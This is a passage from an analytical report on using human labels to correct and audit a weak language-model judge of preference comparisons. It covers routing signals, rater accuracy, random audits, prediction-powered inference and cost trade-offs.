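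At the same yield of 0.3 net corrections per label, closing the whole gap takes 5,000 human labels, or half the dataset. This estimate is optimistic because the signal normally finds fewer mistakes per label as the project routes more comparisons. If the raters are right 80 percent of the time, the judge must be right on 90 percent of the comparisons it keeps for the full dataset to reach 85 percent. The signal would then have to route 2,500 of the judge's 3,000 mistakes to the raters, which requires a ranking score of about 0.74 or higher, where 0.5 is chance.

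### How many mistakes the nuanced clauses contain

The plan looks better if the project cares most about one nuanced clause. Suppose this clause governs 500 of the 10,000 comparisons, and the judge is right on 55 percent of them. The budget covers all 500, so the project doesn't need a signal to choose which of them to route. Raters with 80 percent accuracy raise accuracy on the clause by 25 points, but overall accuracy by only 1.25 points, to 71.25 percent. If the 85 percent judge gets only 70 percent of this clause's comparisons right, the weak judge with human help does better on the clause and far worse on everything else.

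A clause with 500 comparisons is unusually large, though. If 75 clauses come up equally often, each governs about 133 of the 10,000 comparisons, and the budget covers fewer than four clauses. Ten nuanced clauses would govern 1,333 comparisons, and at 55 percent accuracy the weak judge would get 600 of them wrong. It would make its other 2,400 mistakes on the 65 ordinary clauses, and a better judge would avoid many of these. The mistakes on nuanced clauses may be few enough to afford human labels for, but they are only a fifth of the judge's mistakes. The premise fits a judge that is generally good but bad at a few clauses better than one that is weak throughout.

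### Finding a weak judge's mistakes

A weak judge may also be worse at signalling its mistakes. Jung and colleagues measured both accuracy and the ranking score of the judge's probability for three judges:

| Judge | Accuracy, chat | Ranking score, chat | Accuracy, summaries | Ranking score, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 72.4% | 0.642 | 76.0% | 0.731 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.4% | 0.581 | 66.7% | 0.653 |
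| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 0.457 | 66.1% | 0.613 |

On chat answers, Mistral-7B's ranking score was below chance, so routing by its probability would have been no better than picking comparisons at random. For the 70 percent judge in the example, routing 500 comparisons at random adds only half a percentage point.

A weak judge's confidence can be a useful signal if it is measured well. With simulated annotators, both weaker judges reached 0.632 on chat answers, about as high as GPT-4-turbo's plain probability. Averaging over both answer orders also gave another small model, Qwen2.5-14B, a good ranking score. But *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* warns that a judge's risk of disagreeing with people may not fall steadily as its confidence rises.

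### Better decisions and their effect on training

A weak judge makes it easier to satisfy one premise of routing, that people decide better than the judge. Raters who are right 80 percent of the time beat a judge that is right 70 percent of the time, even on comparisons chosen at random. The 30-point advantage on routed cases is harder to justify. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people led the AI system by 11 points on the routed sentences, and the later study of more varied tasks found almost no gain from routing. With an 11-point lead, 500 routed cases yield about 54 net corrections, an improvement of half a percentage point. The fact-checking study also paid for more than five ratings per sentence. At that rate, 500 ratings cover about 90 cases and yield ten corrections.

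If the aim is to correct as many labels as possible, one rater per case is better than three. Three raters who are each right 80 percent of the time, and who err independently, produce a correct majority in about 90 percent of cases. But 500 labels then cover only 166 cases, and the net gain falls from 150 corrections to 66. The drawback of using one rater is that a single label can't show whether the public is split on a case.

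RLTHF provides the most encouraging evidence for the premise about training, since its cheaper judge ended up about level with GPT-4o. But its simulated raters gave flawless, unusually regular labels, which real raters are unlikely to do under a nuanced clause.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* shows that a small reward model can learn from strong judges with human guidance, but it does not show that people can make up for a weak judge. Human labels guided the training data, though a group of strong language models produced many more labels than people did. The smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o as a judge, and one with 8 billion parameters reached 79.3.

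The same paper gives a reason to expect little from a gain of one or two points in label accuracy. When reward models improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, their scores on newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Several studies it cites found a weak or even inverse link between RewardBench scores and the quality of the models trained with those reward models. A project should therefore check the assistant's answers under the clause rather than assume that better labels have improved them.

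### What a weaker judge costs in human labels

Jung and colleagues tested cascades, which are sequences of judges that leave some comparisons for people. At a target of 80 percent agreement on chat answers, the cascade ending with GPT-4-turbo left 22.4 percent of comparisons for people, and the weaker one left 31.7 percent. The weaker judges therefore required 930 more human labels per 10,000 comparisons, an increase of 42 percent.

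Two earlier studies provide a rough price for those labels. Kirk and colleagues paid online raters £9 an hour, and Jain and colleagues' workers checked about 25 sentences an hour. At those rates, a label costs 36 pence before fees, and 930 cost about £335. The stronger sequence is cheaper overall unless it costs at least 3.3 pence more per comparison. Reading two long answers takes longer than checking a sentence, so using the weaker judges probably costs more than this estimate.

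A project with a budget of 500 labels can't get this guarantee from either sequence of judges, so it must keep many labels that the judges gave with low confidence.

### Why part of the budget should go to a random audit

Routed labels can't measure the judge's overall accuracy, because the project selected those comparisons for being doubtful. In the example, the judge agrees with the raters on half of the routed cases, which is no better than chance, but its overall accuracy is 70 percent.

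Agreement between the judge and human raters on routed cases is also a misleading measure of progress. When the project improves its judge, the judge becomes confident about some comparisons it used to send to people. The comparisons that still reach the raters are harder on average, so agreement on them may fall even though the judge has improved.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) points out a related problem with judges that abstain. If a judge abstains more often on one model's good answers than on another's, the labels it does give will misrepresent how the two models compare.

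A random audit avoids these problems and lowers accuracy only slightly. Suppose the project sends people 400 comparisons chosen by the signal and 100 chosen at random, instead of 500 chosen by the signal. Each random label yields only 0.1 net corrections on average, so total net corrections fall from 150 to 130, and overall accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points.

In return, the project learns how often the judge agrees with people, to within about 10 percentage points, and sees some of the judge's confident mistakes. It can also test the routing signal. If the judge agrees with people about as often on the routed comparisons as on the random ones, the signal probably doesn't help find the judge's mistakes.

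The audit measures the judge's agreement with human raters, which isn't the same as its accuracy. If the raters are right 80 percent of the time, the judge is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on only 62 percent of comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Having several raters label some of the audited comparisons would help the project estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the raters.

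### Combining the audit with the judge's own labels

Prediction-powered inference makes an audit more precise by using the judge's labels on everything that people haven't checked. Suppose the project wants to know what share of its trained assistant's answers satisfy clause 23. The judge checks 10,000 answers and passes 80 percent. People check a random 500 other answers and pass 71 percent, whereas the judge passes 82 percent of the same 500. The judge was 11 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 11 = 69 percent:

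estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the audited set

Assuming the human labels are correct, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. When the judge's labels have little to do with people's, the correction can add more noise than the large set removes, so improved versions of the method give those labels less weight.

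How much this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. With unlimited judge labels, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if people label a uniform random sample and all labels are yes-or-no. Their main theorem then covers a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case ρ² is at most one half. Each human label is then worth at most two, so the judge saves at most half of the human labels, even if it checks a million answers for nothing.

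This limit applies even when the judge agrees with people most of the time. Suppose 90 percent of the assistant's answers satisfy a clause, and a judge passes a random 90 percent of answers without reading them. It will agree with people 82 percent of the time, and its pass rate will exactly match the true rate. But its labels are useless for the audit because they carry no information about which answers fail.

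A weak judge usually saves far less than half. Suppose 75 percent of the assistant's answers satisfy the clause, and the judge is right 70 percent of the time on good and bad answers alike. Then ρ² is only 0.125, and 500 human labels are worth about 570. With an 85 percent judge, they are worth about 860. (The limit of two doesn't apply to the better judge, since it is right more often than the assistant succeeds, but its labels don't reach that limit anyway.)

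In experiments with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern. On multiple-choice questions, a yes-or-no judge more than doubled the value of human labels only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. On chat comparisons, GPT-4 came close to doubling their value in some cases but never doubled it.

The judge's probabilities contain more information than its verdicts, and using them raised the value somewhat. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found a similar benefit in regressions that used language models' labels for three sets of social-science texts. When the estimates were corrected with human labels, using probabilities reduced their error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3 to 21 percent. Without that correction, probabilities helped in only five.

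An uncorrected judge can rank two assistants in the wrong order. If the judge answers yes-or-no questions and both assistants are right wherever it is right, the better assistant can only be ahead on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those correct answers as mistakes, so it gives the better assistant the lower score. A project could make the same error if it used its weak judge to compare an assistant trained on that judge's labels with one trained on a stronger judge's labels.

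These results all concern estimating averages, such as a judge's accuracy or the share of answers that satisfy a clause. They don't limit the value of human labels for training, where a reward model can apply a correction to many similar comparisons. The theorem is about how precisely one can estimate a single number, so it doesn't imply that judges can replace at most half of the human labels in a training set.

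### Choosing which comparisons to audit

The theorem assumes that every comparison has the same chance of human review. A project can instead review doubtful comparisons more often, as long as every comparison has some chance of review and the project records that chance. Each human label is then weighted in inverse proportion to its comparison's chance of review. Survey researchers have long used this principle, and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on it.

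Suppose the signal marks 800 of the 10,000 comparisons as doubtful. The project sends half of these to people, along with 100 of the other 9,200:

| | Comparisons | Human labels | Judge agrees | Each label stands for | Estimated agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 800 | 400 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Others | 9,200 | 100 | 72 | 92 | 6,624 |

The weighted estimate is 7,024 agreements out of 10,000, or 70 percent, while the plain average of the 500 labels is 54 percent. The weighted estimate is still imprecise because it depends mostly on the 100 labels that each represent 92 comparisons.

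Gao and colleagues show that the most precise audit favours comparisons whose human label is hardest to predict from what is known beforehand. This conflicts with Lail's advice to leave out comparisons on which people genuinely disagree. Labelling those comparisons is a poor use of money when the goal is to correct labels, but they should get extra labels when the goal is to estimate an average, because nothing known in advance predicts how a person will vote. No single set of comparisons is therefore best for both purposes.

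Selecting items for audit more carefully helped only a little in the paper's simulations. With 10,000 items and about 500 human labels, a uniform audit with prediction-powered inference gave a 95 percent interval 7.4 points wide. The paper's own method, which learns where to audit as labels come in, narrowed it to 7.0 points. Without any judge, 500 labels would give an interval about 8.8 points wide. With the statistical method unchanged, selecting items by the judges' uncertainty did about as well as selecting at random, while selecting by disagreement among the judges did markedly worse. The signals that a project uses for routing may therefore not help in an audit.

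Gao and colleagues also measured how often a recent judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with users' choices on Chatbot Arena. It agreed about 62 percent of the time, and their method needed about 870 human labels to estimate this rate to within 5 percentage points, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. Both methods let a project check the result after every label and stop as soon as it is precise enough, but this flexibility requires more labels. If the project fixes its audit size in advance, a plain random sample of about 360 labels gives the same precision.

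Rater error also affects how to interpret the 62 percent. That rate is expected if the judge is right 70 percent of the time and users are right 80 percent of the time, but a much better judge and noisier users could produce it too. The analysis treats the users' choices as free of noise.

Other recent methods accept a little bias in exchange for a smaller error. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement on the full dataset. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error by 18.7 percent compared with random selection, equivalent to saving about a third of the annotations. If agreement among models is unrelated to agreement with people, the chosen subset is effectively random, so the project loses little. The method estimates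 how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores, so a project would have to adapt it to choices between two answers.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a judge misses failures and how often it raises false alarms, and keep both rates within bounds suggested by the human labels. They group comparisons into bands by the judge's confidence and do this separately for each band. With few labels, the squared error was up to about 30 percent lower than with the best alternative. This approach suits a routing project, where the judge's confidence is already known, but people must label some comparisons in every band, even where the judge is most confident.

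These methods all depend on the quality of the first labels. *AURA* (2026) also selects comparisons for people to verify, and revises which of the judge's labels it trusts as people's answers come in. The paper warns that the initial trusted labels may come from the same noisy judge the project wants to audit. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares human audits with and without a language model's help, but only on multiple-choice questions and with simulated auditing. The paper acknowledges that it did not fully model noisy human labels or open-ended answers, and a nuanced clause involves both.

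### Other uses of the same money

At 36 pence each, 500 human labels cost £180. The table compares what a project with 10,000 comparisons and a 70 percent judge could gain for up to that amount:

| Use of the money | Assumption | Net gain in correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 labels on random comparisons | Raters are right on 80%, the judge on 70% | 50 |
| 500 labels on one nuanced clause | Raters are right on 80%, the judge on 55% | 125 |
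| 500 labels on routed comparisons | Raters are right on 80%, the judge on 50% | 150 |
| 25 labels as worked examples in the prompt | The judge improves by 5 points | 500 |
| A stronger judge for every comparison | The new judge is right on 85% | 1,500 |

The stronger judge is clearly the better choice if the project can get one at this price. Spread over all 10,000 comparisons, £180 is 1.8 pence each, more than ten times what Han and Kim paid per label for their five judges. It is less certain that the extra money would buy the assumed 15 points. It may do so for clauses about facts or clear writing, where a better model knows more and makes fewer mistakes. It is less likely to for clause 23 if both models interpret "balanced" the same way, and the most accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In that case, human labels can reveal a misreading that the more expensive judge would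 repeat.

Jung and colleagues gave their simulated annotators the same 25 human-labelled comparisons as worked examples throughout. On chat answers, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 64.4 to 69.4 percent and Mistral-7B's from 61.8 to 68.4 percent, while GPT-4-turbo gained only one point. On summaries, the three models gained between 2.8 and 5.8 points. Examples therefore seem to help weak judges most, and the gain applies to every comparison the judge makes.

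Some of the gain may come from running the judge five times instead of once. When coin flips replaced the human labels, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on summaries still rose by 1.9 points, compared with 2.8 with the human labels. On chat answers, coin flips lowered its accuracy slightly. Jung and colleagues report no such test for the weaker judges, whose gains matter most here.

These experiments also measured which answer people preferred overall, not which one fitted a clause better. Examples about balance won't help a judge decide which answer is more concise. Collecting 25 examples for each of 75 clauses would take 1,875 labels, almost four times the budget, so a project would have to reserve examples for the few clauses that the judge applies worst. For each new comparison, it could then retrieve the most similar human-labelled pairs, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* does.

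A project can also use human labels to fit a formula that corrects the judge's ratings. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* models the difference between a judge's ratings and people's as a combination of measurable features, and reports better agreement with people for six judges on two benchmarks. If length is one of the features, such a correction could remove a consistent preference for long answers from every comparison. It could correct a misreading of clause 23 only if someone had found a feature that tracks the misreading. Rewriting the clause uses even less of the human budget where the original statements make its meaning clear, though the project still needs some human labels to test the new wording.

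One human label can serve several of these uses. A label from the random audit helps measure the judge's accuracy, corrects one comparison, and can later become a worked example in the judge's prompt. But once it is in the prompt, the project can no longer use it to test the judge, and needs new random labels to find out whether the examples have helped.
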